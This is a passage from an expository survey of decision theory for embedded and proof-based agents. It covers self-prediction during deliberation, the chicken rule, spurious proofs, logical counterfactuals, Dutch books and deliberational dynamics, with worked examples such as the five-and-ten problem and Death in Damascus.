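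One solution is to treat conditional probabilities as basic, without deriving them from P(A). The philosopher Frank Ramsey, whom Liu and Price quote, thought it evident that a person could have a degree of belief in q given p "without a definite degree of belief in p". Hájek favours this approach for separate reasons, although he rejects the strong thesis. Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, gives the agent a separate set of probabilities for each course of action. In the set for taking the ten, for example, the agent is certain that it will take the ten. The agent never combines the sets, so it never needs an overall probability for either act.

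This removes the division by zero, but an embedded agent still needs a way to find the right probabilities for an action it won't take. If it derives them from proofs about the world, a spurious proof can make them wrong.

### Gaps in belief

Giving up probabilities for one's own acts also affects other beliefs. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he has no probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either.

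The same holds when the connection is weaker. Suppose she has a 90 per cent chance of worrying if he goes to Iraq and a 10 per cent chance if he goes to Italy. If he thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she will worry, a formula that Rabinowicz gives fixes his probability for Iraq at

(0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent who thinks the predictor is reliable could similarly infer the probability that she will take one box from her probability that the million dollars is there. Under the strong thesis, she would therefore have no probability for the million. A causal decision theorist doesn't need one here, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever the probability is. Hájek points out that causal decision theory may need such probabilities in other problems. Spohn avoids the difficulty by treating an agent's acts as evidence only for what they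 cause, so from her own perspective her choice is not evidence about an earlier prediction.

Hájek also finds it odd that the probabilities should disappear when deliberation starts and return when it ends. On the standard Bayesian view, people change their probabilities in response to evidence, and starting to think about the wine list is not evidence about what they will order. He sees no reason why the person deciding should be less able to predict her choice than an onlooker. She has the same evidence about her past choices, and she can notice which way she is leaning.

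Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. Their example is a detective, Marple, who was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something important, and she is still working out what it means. Saying that she is 75 per cent confident would now be misleading, but she has not yet reached a new figure. They argue that someone who is deliberating is also updating their beliefs, in this case about what they will do.

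The analogy makes the gaps less mysterious, but it does not show that deliberation has to produce them. Marple could keep her old figure in mind until she has a better one. Liu and Price accept this and base their stronger argument on what the philosopher Richard Moran calls transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you normally consider the weather rather than examine your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do, you normally answer by considering what to do.

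In their illustration, the owner of a guest house asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning and whether he expects to order it. If she had asked about tomorrow, he could have predicted his order from his habits. But he is still deciding about today's toast, so her second question only repeats the first. He will learn what he is going to order by deciding, and while he is deciding, he cannot find out from evidence about himself.

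A phone in the guest's pocket could still predict his order. Liu and Price say this would not be his own prediction, because the phone does not share responsibility for his decision. They concede that the thesis fails if "agent" covers the guest and his phone together, or if an old expectation still counts as a probability while he ignores it. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether the thesis forbids having a prediction or only using one. In a reply to Hájek, Vavova describes the thesis as the view that people should not consider evidence about their likely choices while deliberating, whereas Hájek takes it to forbid the probabilities themselves. In a 2015 talk, Price suggested that agents may have these probabilities but that the probabilities do not guide the decision. Hájek considers this a retreat, since a probability that does not guide a decision is still a probability.

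Their answer about the phone is harder to apply to a proof-based agent. The same search that might find a proof of what the agent will do also determines what it does, so the agent can't dismiss the result as someone else's prediction.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

The philosopher David Velleman uses self-fulfilling beliefs to explain why a choice seems open. Suppose a trustworthy billionaire promises to give someone a million dollars if and only if she believes she will become a millionaire. She may have no prior evidence for this belief, but she can adopt it without risk of being wrong.

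According to Velleman, intentions work in a similar way. An intention to go left is a belief that one will go left, and this belief causes one to do so. If a traveller at a fork comes to believe that she will go left, she will, and the same is true of going right. Her existing evidence doesn't compel her to believe one or the other, because either belief would be true if she held it. Velleman calls this epistemic freedom, and it doesn't require her action to be uncaused. Even if only one of the two futures is going to happen, she may predict either one and be correct.

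This freedom depends on whether her decisions are effective. If the friend with the windfall would end up at the track whatever he decided, believing that he will save the money would not make it true, so he would be right to treat his gambling as something to predict. But if deciding to save the money would work, his past behaviour does not oblige him to expect that he will gamble.

Joyce develops this idea into his evidential autonomy thesis, that a deliberating agent is entitled to ignore evidence about what it is likely to do. In his account, an agent becomes more confident that it will decide on an act as that act comes to look better than the alternatives. The traveller's freedom to believe she will take either road gives her no reason to prefer one, so her reasons have to come from the roads themselves.

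Liu and Price argue that Joyce hardly disagrees with Levi on this point. Joyce counts a partly formed intention as a kind of belief, while Ramsey and Levi do not, but all three distinguish such an intention from a forecast based on evidence. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) also holds that a decision gives a person a view of her own future. On this account, she can base that view directly on her reasons for acting, without evidence that she usually does what she has reason to do, because she is entitled to rely on her own agency until something shows that she is wrong.

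Löb's theorem also concerns claims that a proof would make true, but it doesn't give an agent this kind of freedom. Suppose PA could prove both that a proof of "the agent takes the five" would make the agent take the five and that a proof of "the agent takes the ten" would make it take the ten. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove both statements, and since the agent takes only one bill, PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it can prove this for at most one of the two actions. Unlike the traveller, who can compare the roads before she forms a belief, the agent can't choose which statements have proofs.

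### Machines that defy predictions

A prediction can also make itself false. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green one. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and if the prediction is red, it flashes green. Such a device is easy to build and can be deterministic.

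It nevertheless seems to conflict with a claim about determinism. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intelligence that knew the laws of nature and the position and motion of every particle could predict everything that would ever happen. But if this intelligence has to reveal its prediction to the box, the prediction will be wrong. More time or computing power would not help, because the box always responds after receiving the prediction.

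Ismael responds that determinism does not imply that such an intelligence could exist inside the universe. The laws determine the future only from the total state of the world. However many facts a predictor inside the world collects, they never establish that nothing else exists, so something it has not observed could always interfere with the event it is trying to predict. Under relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so an event even slightly in the future can depend on influences that could not yet have reached the predictor.

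So even if the world determines what a person will do, it doesn't follow that she or anyone else in it could know this beforehand. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a stronger limit, that a free agent's actions are not always predictable, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it does not choose at random.

The proof-based agents in Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem have the complete code of their small worlds, so they do not lack information in Ismael's sense. Their situation resembles her example only in that a prediction can affect the act it concerns. Under the chicken rule, an agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take, which makes it a counterpredictive device with respect to its own formal system. A set theorist can still prove what a PA-based agent with the rule will do, just as an onlooker who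 says nothing to the box can predict it correctly.

However, the box doesn't deliberate and has no reason to prefer red to green, so its ability to falsify every prediction it receives isn't enough to make its next flash an open choice.

### News from the future

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow considers agents who receive reliable news about what their choices will lead to. Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge caused by the future event itself, as it might be if an oracle could see the future in the way other people remember the past. Ordinary knowledge that it will snow next winter doesn't count. Gallow argues that cases of foreknowledge create no new problem for causal decision theory, though many philosophers have thought that they do.

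Gallow starts with a simpler case that involves an accurate prediction instead of an oracle. An agent may take the left box or the right box, which have the same contents. If the predictor expected her to take the left box, both contain $100. If it expected her to take the right box, both contain $10. An evidential decision theorist takes the left box, because learning that she had taken it would be good news. For a causal decision theorist, both boxes are worth

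$100 × P(left) + $10 × P(right).

If she thinks she is 50 per cent likely to go left, she expects $55 from each box. If she thinks she is 90 per cent likely to go left, she expects $91 from each. Her prediction of her own choice changes how much money she expects, but it never gives her a reason to prefer one box.

Gallow accepts that taking the left box seems right. As the agent leans towards taking it, she becomes more confident that the boxes contain $100, so she controls what she believes about the money, but it is a mistake to think that she also controls the money. This limits epistemic freedom, since the traveller's belief that she will go left can make itself true but can't change what someone put at the end of the road yesterday.

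In another of Gallow's examples, Santa has given you and your sister a gift each, one containing a popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on one of them, and an oracle tells you that the gift you will put it on contains the toy. Causal decision theory gives you no reason to put the sticker on one gift rather than the other, because Santa has already packed both. If yours contains the toy, it would still contain the toy if you put the sticker on your sister's. The oracle makes the same mistake more tempting, because it seems obvious that you should put the sticker on your own gift.

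Suppose an oracle tells an agent that it will take the five-dollar bill rather than the ten. If the agent is certain of this, the usual definition of conditional probability gives 0/0 for the probability of any outcome given that it takes the ten. Gallow's version of causal decision theory avoids this problem with a function that specifies what would happen if the agent took each action, even in worlds where it takes a different one. The agent can therefore still value taking the ten at $10, so it should take the ten. If the agent reliably follows this theory, no oracle could truthfully tell it that it will take the five.

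Like the causal decision theorist, an agent with the chicken rule would take the ten if it proved that it would take the five. But it would do so only because of the prediction, while the causal decision theorist would take the ten because ten dollars is more than five.

### Does the chicken rule keep a choice open?

Levi's weak thesis is the philosophical view closest to the chicken rule. Under both, an agent cannot rule out any of its options before it chooses, but it can consider one option much more likely than another. The rule therefore does not implement the strong thesis.

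Levi's view and the chicken rule differ in what happens if the agent has already ruled an option out. Levi thinks that an action the agent is certain it won't take is not available to it, so the agent must avoid or give up that certainty if it wants to deliberate about the action. An agent with the chicken rule immediately takes any action it proves it won't take. Some readers of Slepnev's post described another agent, which they called fatalist, that ignores any such action. Like Levi, it treats the action as unavailable, but it does nothing to avoid the proof.

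The chicken rule also does less than Spohn wants, because it still lets an agent reason that if it crosses the troll's bridge, a fault in its logic made it cross. Spohn's model of a decision rules out this inference by giving the agent's present acts no causes. It is unclear how to build his principle into a proof-based agent, though, because nobody in that debate had a satisfactory way to remove the causes of a logical fact.

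Those who think that the chicken rule captures the openness of a choice can point out that a deterministic program can return only one action. Any openness in its choice must therefore depend on what the agent can establish. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, which compares several philosophical accounts, likewise examines why a person's options appear open without assuming that they are. The chicken rule gives a precise answer for a program: for each action, the agent's formal system is consistent with the agent taking it, so the agent can consider what would follow without contradicting anything it has proved.

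An obvious objection is that the rule creates this openness by making the agent defy any proof of what he will do, whatever the merits of his options. If the friend with the windfall followed it, he would save the money if he proved that he would gamble it, and gamble it if he proved that he would save it. The choice facing Velleman's traveller is open for nearly the opposite reason, which is that any belief she adopts about it will come true.

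The traveller's choice also stops being open when she makes it, because she then knows which way she is going. For an agent with an oracle and the chicken rule, the choice stays open within the agent's own formal system, because the system cannot prove what the agent did even after an observer has seen it.

A defender of the rule can answer that this problem arises only in the version with an oracle. In Nesov's finite version, PA can prove what the agent does, but only with a proof too long for the agent's search to find. The agent's choice therefore stays open until the agent completes the calculation that makes it. Spohn says roughly the same about people, whose predictions of their present choices follow from their decisions.

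This defence convincingly explains when the agent can know its choice. It makes the rule look less important, though, because the length of the calculation now keeps the choice open, and the rule only protects the agent from shorter proofs. Slepnev's later agent, which has no explicit chicken rule, chooses well even when it can prove that it will take the ten-dollar bill. Its proof depends on no other outcome being better than ten dollars. The agent that takes the five also proves what it will do, but its proof doesn't depend on five dollars being better than ten.

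## What does "if I did this" mean when the agent will do something else?

An agent that is going to take a five-dollar bill can still ask what it would get by taking the ten. The answer is obviously ten dollars. But the agent never takes the ten, so no actual event makes this a better answer than "zero dollars", which is what a spurious proof gives. Philosophers and logicians disagree about what makes "if I take the ten, I get $10" right and "if I take the ten, I get $0" wrong, and about whether an agent can use the right conditional while it is still deciding.

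### Material conditionals before the choice

Many decision theorists think that deliberation requires counterfactuals, which the standard theory of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis explains by ranking possible worlds according to their similarity to the actual one. The material conditional looks like a poor substitute, since it is true whenever its first part is false. But Bonanno (2020) argues in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation* that it is enough for an agent that has not yet decided.

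In Bonanno's model, a possible world specifies the environment, the agent's action and the outcome. The agent believes a conditional if it is true in every world that the agent considers possible. In the choice between the two bills, there are two such worlds:

| Action | Payoff | "If ten, then 10" | "If ten, then 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| takes the five | 5 | true | true |
| takes the ten | 10 | true | false |

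The agent believes the honest conditional, which is true in both worlds, but not the misleading one, which is false in the world where the agent takes the ten.

This works only because of Bonanno's central assumption that the agent thinks it might take any of the available actions. Once the agent decides to take the five, it no longer considers the world where it takes the ten possible, so it believes every material conditional about taking the ten. Bonanno accepts this. After the choice, "if I were to take the ten, I would get 10" restates what the agent believed before choosing, which a material conditional can no longer express. Bonanno adds that an agent that does not know what it will choose cannot know that its choice will be rational. The model therefore excludes Hájek's deliberator, who is certain of choosing rationally before finding out which option is rational.

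This argument helps an embedded agent less than it might seem to. Bonanno starts with a function that assigns an outcome to every combination of environment and action, and derives the possible worlds from it. The world where the agent takes the ten pays 10 because the function assigns it that payoff. Emmy, the embedded agent, has no such function to start with. Bonanno asks how much logic a theorist needs to model deliberation, and the answer doesn't explain how an agent could find the right worlds for itself.

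Bonanno also assumes that environment and action are independent. If the agent thinks it might take one action in a certain environment, it must think it might take any other action in that environment too. This would prevent the mistake at the troll's bridge, where the agent thinks that if its logic is consistent, it might stay but won't cross. But in Newcomb's problem, the assumption rules out the belief that the opaque box is full if the agent takes one box and empty if it takes both, so an agent that satisfies the assumption takes both boxes.

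To defend independence, Bonanno adapts a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but not at the cost of his own life, and he is sure that he isn't one. A friend tells him about a study in which every psychopath was equally sure, compared with only a fraction q of other people. If a fraction p of people are psychopaths, the probability that someone this sure is a psychopath is

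p / (p + (1 − p)q).

If p and q are both 1 per cent, this is about 50 per cent, so Paul decides not to press. His friend then adds that every psychopath in the study chose to press. Paul's decision now shows that he is not a psychopath, so apparently he should press after all. Bonanno concludes that a theory of deliberation should not let agents treat their own beliefs or choices as evidence.

But Paul keeps reversing his decision only because he treats a tentative plan as settled and then reconsiders it. An evidential decision theorist would compare pressing, which would be a sign that Paul might be about to kill himself, with not pressing, which would be a sign that he is safe. If the risk is large enough, on this theory he should not press, and the evidence that he is safe gives him no reason to change his mind.

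### Impossible suppositions

If a program returns 5, "the program returns 10" is logically impossible as well as false. A conditional that supposes something impossible is called a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein point out that some counterpossibles are intuitive. People can describe how internet encryption would fail if P equalled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The description would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. But everything follows from a contradiction, so formal logic alone gives no reason to prefer one counterpossible to another.

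One way to choose between them uses a graph with arrows from each event to the events it influences. To evaluate an option, the theorist cuts the arrows that lead into the agent's action, sets the action to that option and recalculates everything that depends on it. Setting the action to "ten" gives a payoff of 10, whatever the agent will actually do. Because the cut removes the causes of the choice, an agent with such a graph could use this kind of conditional before or after it knows its choice.

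Problems arise when the agent's choice is connected to something it does not cause. Suppose the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they take different bills. A causal graph has a separate node for each twin's action. Cutting the arrows into the agent's node leaves its twin with a fixed probability p of taking the ten, so the agent values the ten at 10p and the five at 5(1 − p). If the agent thinks its twin is less than one-third likely to take the ten, it takes the five. So does its twin, and each gets 5 when it could have had 10.

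A better graph would have a node for the output of the shared program, with arrows to both actions, so that setting this node to "ten" changes both. Soares and Fallenstein see this as a natural way to formalize updateless decision theory, but they know of no general method for drawing the graph. The agent would have to recognise its own program even if the twin's copy were disguised or written in another programming language. It would also need to know how a change in its output affects programs that only resemble it or contain a rough model of it. So to draw the graph, the agent would already need most of the information it wanted to get from it.

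Soares and Fallenstein's other approach replaces the graph with the proof search they applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs. They offer it as a definition of the best action rather than a practical program, so they let it use an oracle that determines what PA can prove. The definition can pick the wrong action for a program that ignores the search, because PA proves misleading conditionals about the actions that program does not take. Their example is a program that always returns Low.

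When the agent evaluates its own options, it can use the proof search before it knows its choice, because acting on what it proves keeps such conditionals from doing harm. But the search doesn't help if the outcome depends on chance, or if PA is too weak to prove what an action leads to. PA can be too weak when other agents are searching for proofs about what this one will do. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic a program would break by returning something it does not return, and what that would do to other programs. They are not sure such questions have meaningful answers.

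### Short proofs and long proofs

Another proposal came out of a MIRI workshop, and Garrabrant wrote it up as an informal conjecture. Under this conjecture, a result is a genuine consequence of an action if PA has a short proof that the action leads to it and any proof that it does not is much longer. This gives the right answer in the simplest choice between the bills, because the proof that taking the ten pays 10 needs only a couple of lines of the world's code, while a proof that it pays 0 has to use the agent's code as well.

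Comparing proof lengths is attractive for a deliberator because it could still work after the agent knows its choice. If an agent worked out that it would take the five but did not add that fact to its axioms, it could still see that the correct conditional about the ten had a shorter proof than the misleading ones. If it did add the fact, the misleading conditionals would have very short proofs too.

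However, the length of a proof can depend on things unrelated to an action's value. In cousin_it's variation on the problem, a pointless calculation before the ten-dollar payment lengthens the legitimate proof and leaves the spurious one about the same length. Eisenstat's counterexample, the version of the bridge problem without a troll, is more damaging. In it, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 2 unless it finds a proof that action 1 yields 10.

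PA proves that action 1 pays 0, by showing that the opposite leads to a contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0. Then PA is consistent, by the code of the world.
2. The agent took action 1, so PA proves that action 1 pays 10.
3. PA can verify that the agent finds this proof, so PA also proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.
4. The agent gets 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
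5. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

The proofs differ in length when the agent searches only proofs of up to n characters. According to *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, the length of the argument above then grows only with the logarithm of n, which is roughly the number of digits in n. Any proof that action 1 yields 10 must be longer than n characters, since the agent would otherwise find it and take action 1. PA does have such a proof, which traces the agent's whole run, establishes that the agent takes action 2, and infers trivially that action 1 yields 10 because the agent does not take it. The test therefore picks the conditional that seems wrong, because its proof is shorter than the proof of the one that seems right.

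Someone might reply that intuitions about impossible situations are unreliable. Eisenstat allows that a person could reasonably be unsure whether action 1 would have yielded 10 or 0. But a test that gives 0 with certainty is hard to accept.

Researchers kept trying to save the idea. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* defines a distance between statements in terms of proof length, but an update to the post reports that this version also fails. *Counterfactual Induction* builds counterfactuals based on proof length into a variant of logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. This gives a definite answer about what happens in each impossible world, but it requires a more general notion of probability. The answers may still be wrong, and Eisenstat's example is a reason to doubt answers that depend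 on proof length.

### Betting against one's own expectations

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that any rational agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for an action should be equal. The conditional expectation is what the agent would expect to get if it learned that it had taken the action. The counterfactual expectation is the value the agent uses when it decides, whatever theory that value comes from. If the two differ, a bookmaker can sell the agent a series of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever the agent does.

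Suppose the agent thinks it is 20 per cent likely to take the ten. When it decides, it values the ten at $10. But it believes it would probably take the ten only if it had a fault, and repairs would cost $4 on average, so its expected value conditional on taking the ten is $6.

Before the agent decides, the bookmaker offers it a bet. If the agent takes the ten, the bookmaker will pay it the difference between $10 and what it ends up with. If it takes the five, the bet is void. The agent values the bet at 0.2 × ($10 − $6) = $0.80, so it pays $0.40 for it.

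As the agent chooses a bill, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for 20 cents. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it takes the ten, it expects to end up with $10, so the bet would pay nothing. If it takes the five, the bet is void. So it sells the bet whichever bill it takes, and is 20 cents worse off.

The agent made no new observation in between, so the loss cannot be explained by something it learned. The bookmaker needed no information that the agent lacked. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) give a related argument against causal decision theory in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe a single choice in which the theory recommends an option that loses money on average, and then extend it to a Dutch book.

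One critic objected that the trap can fail if the agent takes the ten only when a random device forces it to. The agent then plans to take the five and sell the bet, but it still holds the bet in the rare cases when the device intervenes, which are the only cases where the bet might pay. Demski replied that a theory of rational choice should give good advice to every agent, including this one, and that causal decision theory still recommends the losing trades even if the device prevents the agent from following through.

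A more serious limitation is that the argument applies only to actions that might happen. If the agent is certain that it will not take the ten, it would not pay anything for a bet that depends on taking it, so the bookmaker cannot penalise it for valuing the ten at 0. The agent that takes the five because of a spurious proof is in exactly this situation. Demski grants that the argument does not cover such actions, but expects that realistic agents will seldom be certain of what they will do. A deliberator can therefore use conditional probabilities while its choice remains uncertain, but the usual formula leaves them undefined for any action it has ruled out.

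Demski also concedes that an agent that decides by its conditional expectations refuses to cross the troll's bridge. Demski suggests that the agent might avoid this by having counterfactual expectations that match its conditional ones but aren't calculated from them. Suppose both expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The argument against crossing starts by supposing that the agent has proved that crossing yields −10. This would lower the conditional expectation, but the counterfactual one could stay at 10. The agent would then cross because it expected crossing to be better, and the troll would leave the bridge alone. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore no longer make its own conclusion true, so Löb's theorem would not imply that such a proof exists. Without that proof, the two expectations stay equal, and the bookmaker has no difference to exploit.

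Demski had not worked out how to build an agent like this. Something has to keep the two expectations equal in reality while letting them differ inside a hypothetical argument, and experience alone may not be enough. In a Newcomb problem with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the other, an agent that thinks its choice has no connection with the contents might take only the opaque box as an experiment and receive $10. It would conclude that taking both would have paid $11. It never sees what taking both would have paid on that occasion, so nothing corrects the belief. The proposal also leaves open how the agent should arrive at a value of 10 for the ten-dollar bill.

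### What a decision implies for the agent itself

Jessica Taylor, another researcher on these problems, begins with what the agent believes about itself. The agent believes that it runs on a certain computer, so that whatever it does, the computer does. From this it can reason:

1. If I take the ten, the computer selects the ten.
2. If the computer selects the ten, the ten-dollar bill is picked up.
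3. If the ten-dollar bill is picked up, I get 10.

The agent reasons the same way about the five, compares the results and takes the ten. Taylor calls this subjective implication decision theory, because the agent considers what its decision would imply given its own beliefs.

Taylor's agent can handle the twin without special treatment. If the agent believes that another computer starts in the same state and follows the same rules, then "I take the ten" implies that the other computer takes the ten too. Causal decision theory would change only one computer's action. Taylor's agent supposes something about "my action" and works out the consequences for both computers, so it never has to imagine that a fact of logic has changed.

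This is the easiest of these accounts to recognise as deliberation. The agent can follow every step from an action to a reason for taking it. It can do this before it knows what it will choose, because no step depends on which bill it will take.

Taylor counts a belief about an action as meaningful if taking the action could show the belief to be false. But "if I take the ten, I get 0" passes this test. The agent could refute it by taking the ten, and keeps believing it only because it never does. Taylor later noted that the theory closely resembles proof-based decision theories and has the same problem with spurious conditionals. Taylor suggested the chicken rule as a remedy.

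That remedy raises the bridge problem again. In what Demski calls "inferential" theories, an agent supposes that it will take an action by adding that supposition to what it knows, as it would any new information. Demski says almost all such theories get the bridge wrong, because an agent that has proved that crossing is disastrous must infer disaster when it supposes that it crosses. Demski would prefer to combine this approach with one in which counterfactuals are largely a matter of the agent's own judgement, much as a person's initial probabilities are. Taylor seems to treat the two approaches as parts of a single view, while Demski thinks they begin from very different intuitions.

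### Leaving part of the situation out

In *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong argues that supposing "I take the ten" makes sense only if the description of the situation is incomplete. A complete description of an agent and its surroundings is consistent with only one action, so asking what the agent should do has a trivial answer. Cutting a node in a graph produces an incoherent story in which the agent is the kind that takes the five until the moment of choice, and then takes the ten. Leong prefers to erase some information about the agent, so that several different agents fit the description, and compare how well they do.

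For the two bills, Leong erases everything about the agent except that it takes the five with some unknown probability p. Its average payoff is

5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p,

which is highest when p is 0, so the agent should take the ten. "If I took the ten" now describes an agent that does take it, and nothing in the description contradicts this. No spurious proof can arise, because the information that would rule out the ten is gone. Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten this information while still having it.

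Demski objected that this moves the difficulty to deciding what to erase, and that erasing seems to be a job for a theorist tidying up a problem, not for the agent inside it. Leong replied that the first task was to establish when an outside observer could call a decision good. Leong also argued that without erasure, there is no principled way to say which of the many impossible actions count as options. Demski answered that the agent's program already contains a list of actions to consider, and that the hard part is working out what they lead to.

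Demski's answer seems right about the two bills, since nobody doubts that the ten is an option. But Leong's conditional is easy to use for an agent that doesn't yet know its choice, because its description of itself already leaves that choice out. An agent that does know its choice has to set that knowledge aside, along with everything it could use to recover it. If a twin with different code always acts as the agent does, the agent must also set aside information about the twin, and identifying that information is as hard as drawing the graph that Soares and Fallenstein wanted.

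In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares describes an agent that can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it normally would, in which case it will also have to pay $1,000 for a hospital visit. The agent is told that it takes the $100 if and only if a ray has hit it. An evidential decision theorist reasons that taking the $100 would mean it had been hit and would lose $900 overall, so it takes the $1, and what it was told is true. A causal decision theorist takes the $100 without being hit, so what it was told is false.

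The way an agent chooses therefore helps determine which descriptions of its situation can be true. Soares holds that all decision-making power comes from this. A deterministic agent has to consider actions it will not take, and its program is meant to make returning one of the worse actions contradictory.

Leong found it odd to speak of making an outcome inconsistent when, in a deterministic world, it was inconsistent all along. No one can actually be in an inconsistent situation. Leong preferred to ask how a program would respond to an input representing the situation, since a program can have a response to an input it will never receive.

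Demski defended the literal reading with the example of a perfect predictor who cooks only meals the diner will eat. The diner should refuse any dish she dislikes, even though its arrival would prove that she was going to eat it, because the predictor never serves a dish she is disposed to refuse. Demski also thought "input" was the wrong word, because the prediction might come from the agent's own reasoning rather than from outside.

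The diner can follow this advice before she knows what she will do, but only because she already knows which dishes she dislikes. The agent with a spurious proof believes that taking the five leads to the better outcome, so the advice gives it no reason to take the ten.

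## Is deliberation better described as learning about oneself?

People who are deciding often lean towards one option before they settle on it, and notice that they are leaning. A proof-based agent has no such middle stage, because it either finds a proof about its action or doesn't. Other procedures give the agent a degree of belief about what it will do and let it revise that belief as it thinks. At first sight, these procedures look much more like making up one's mind than proof search does, although philosophers who hold that nobody can have such beliefs while deciding would reject them.

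### Leaning one way and then the other

The philosopher Brian Skyrms began to develop deliberational dynamics, the best-known of these procedures, in 1982. It is easiest to follow in a problem where leaning towards an act changes how good the act looks.

Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago from reliable predictions of where she will be, and she dies if and only if he goes to the city she is in. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, values survival at 10 and death at 0, and charges 1 for the journey:

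| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

If Tereza thinks that Death will probably be in Damascus, fleeing looks better. But Armendt (2019) explains in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* that once she sees she is about to flee, she has new evidence that the book says Aleppo, and staying looks better. She has learned this without observing anything. Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, quotes Skyrms's remark that "it is computation, not perception, that generates the new information".

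Skyrms describes her state of indecision by the probability she gives to each act. The value of this state, called the status quo, is the average of the acts' expected values, weighted by those probabilities. At each step she becomes more confident that she will do whatever looks better than the status quo. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, gives one of Skyrms's rules for this:

new P(A) = (k × P(A) + gain of A) / (k + sum of all gains)

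The gain of an act is the amount by which its expected value exceeds that of the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't. The constant k measures caution, and a higher k means smaller steps.

Suppose Tereza evaluates her options as a causal decision theorist does, and believes that the book is always right. Her probability that Death will be in Aleppo is then the same as her probability p of fleeing. Staying is worth 10p, and fleeing is worth 9(1 − p) − p, or 9 − 10p. If she starts with p = 0.2 and k = 5, the rule gives:

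| Step | p | Stay | Flee | Status quo | Next p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 7.00 | 3.00 | (1 + 4) / (5 + 4) = 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.56 | 3.44 | 4.38 | 2.78 / (5 + 1.17) = 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 0.45 |

Tereza is at first inclined to stay, so she expects Death in Damascus, and fleeing looks much better. A step later, she leans so far towards fleeing that staying looks better. When her probability of fleeing is 0.45, the two acts are worth the same and she has no reason to adjust it further. If she were less cautious, with k = 1, the probability would swing from 0.20 to 0.84, then to 0.11 and back to 0.87.

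Skyrms says a rule "seeks the good" if it raises the probability of an act only when the act is better than the status quo, and raises the total probability of all such acts when there are any. According to Pacuit, all rules that seek the good have the same resting points, so the choice of formula among them doesn't change where deliberation can settle.

The procedure looks odd in an ordinary choice, where leaning towards an act doesn't change its value. Another of Skyrms's rules multiplies the probability of each act by its expected value and divides by the status quo. An agent that starts at even odds between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill then raises the probability of taking the ten from 0.5 to 0.667, 0.8, 0.889 and so on, reaching about 0.995 after eight steps. Harper computes the same sequence for a player in a game whose better move is worth twice the other. The player has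 nothing left to learn after the first stage, but the rule keeps adjusting the probability. Harper concludes that the rule needs a way to cut deliberation short.

The agent also needs to know the value of taking each bill before it can take the first step. If a spurious proof had convinced it that taking the ten was worth 0, the same rule would make it certain of taking the five. Deliberational dynamics describes how an agent might reach a decision given what it thinks its acts are worth, but an embedded agent has trouble working out what they are worth.

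### Self-knowledge in Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an evidential reasoner takes one box because doing so is a sign that the million dollars is there. In the early 1980s, the philosophers Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that someone who knew her own mind well enough would no longer see that choice as a sign.

Suppose she feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has noticed whether she feels it, she learns nothing more about the box's contents from her choice. Real predictors don't cause such a tickle, but Eells thought that whatever a predictor detects about a rational person can influence her choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows those beliefs and desires, which is knowledge Eells called a metatickle, she should also learn nothing more about the box from her choice.

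Let M be the statement that the million is there. For an evidential reasoner, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × P(M | one box), and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × P(M | both boxes) + $1,000. One box therefore looks better if the first probability exceeds the second by more than 0.001. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) starts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so for the argument to work, self-knowledge has to shrink the gap from 0.8 to below 0.001.

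Skyrms showed that it might not. In his model, the gap closes only as the agent becomes certain of what she will do. If she starts out undecided, taking one box looks better, so she leans towards it and the gap narrows. When she is almost certain that she will take one box, the gap reaches 0.001. The two options are then worth the same, so she stops there and never becomes fully certain. Under causal decision theory she must take both boxes, so the two theories still disagree.

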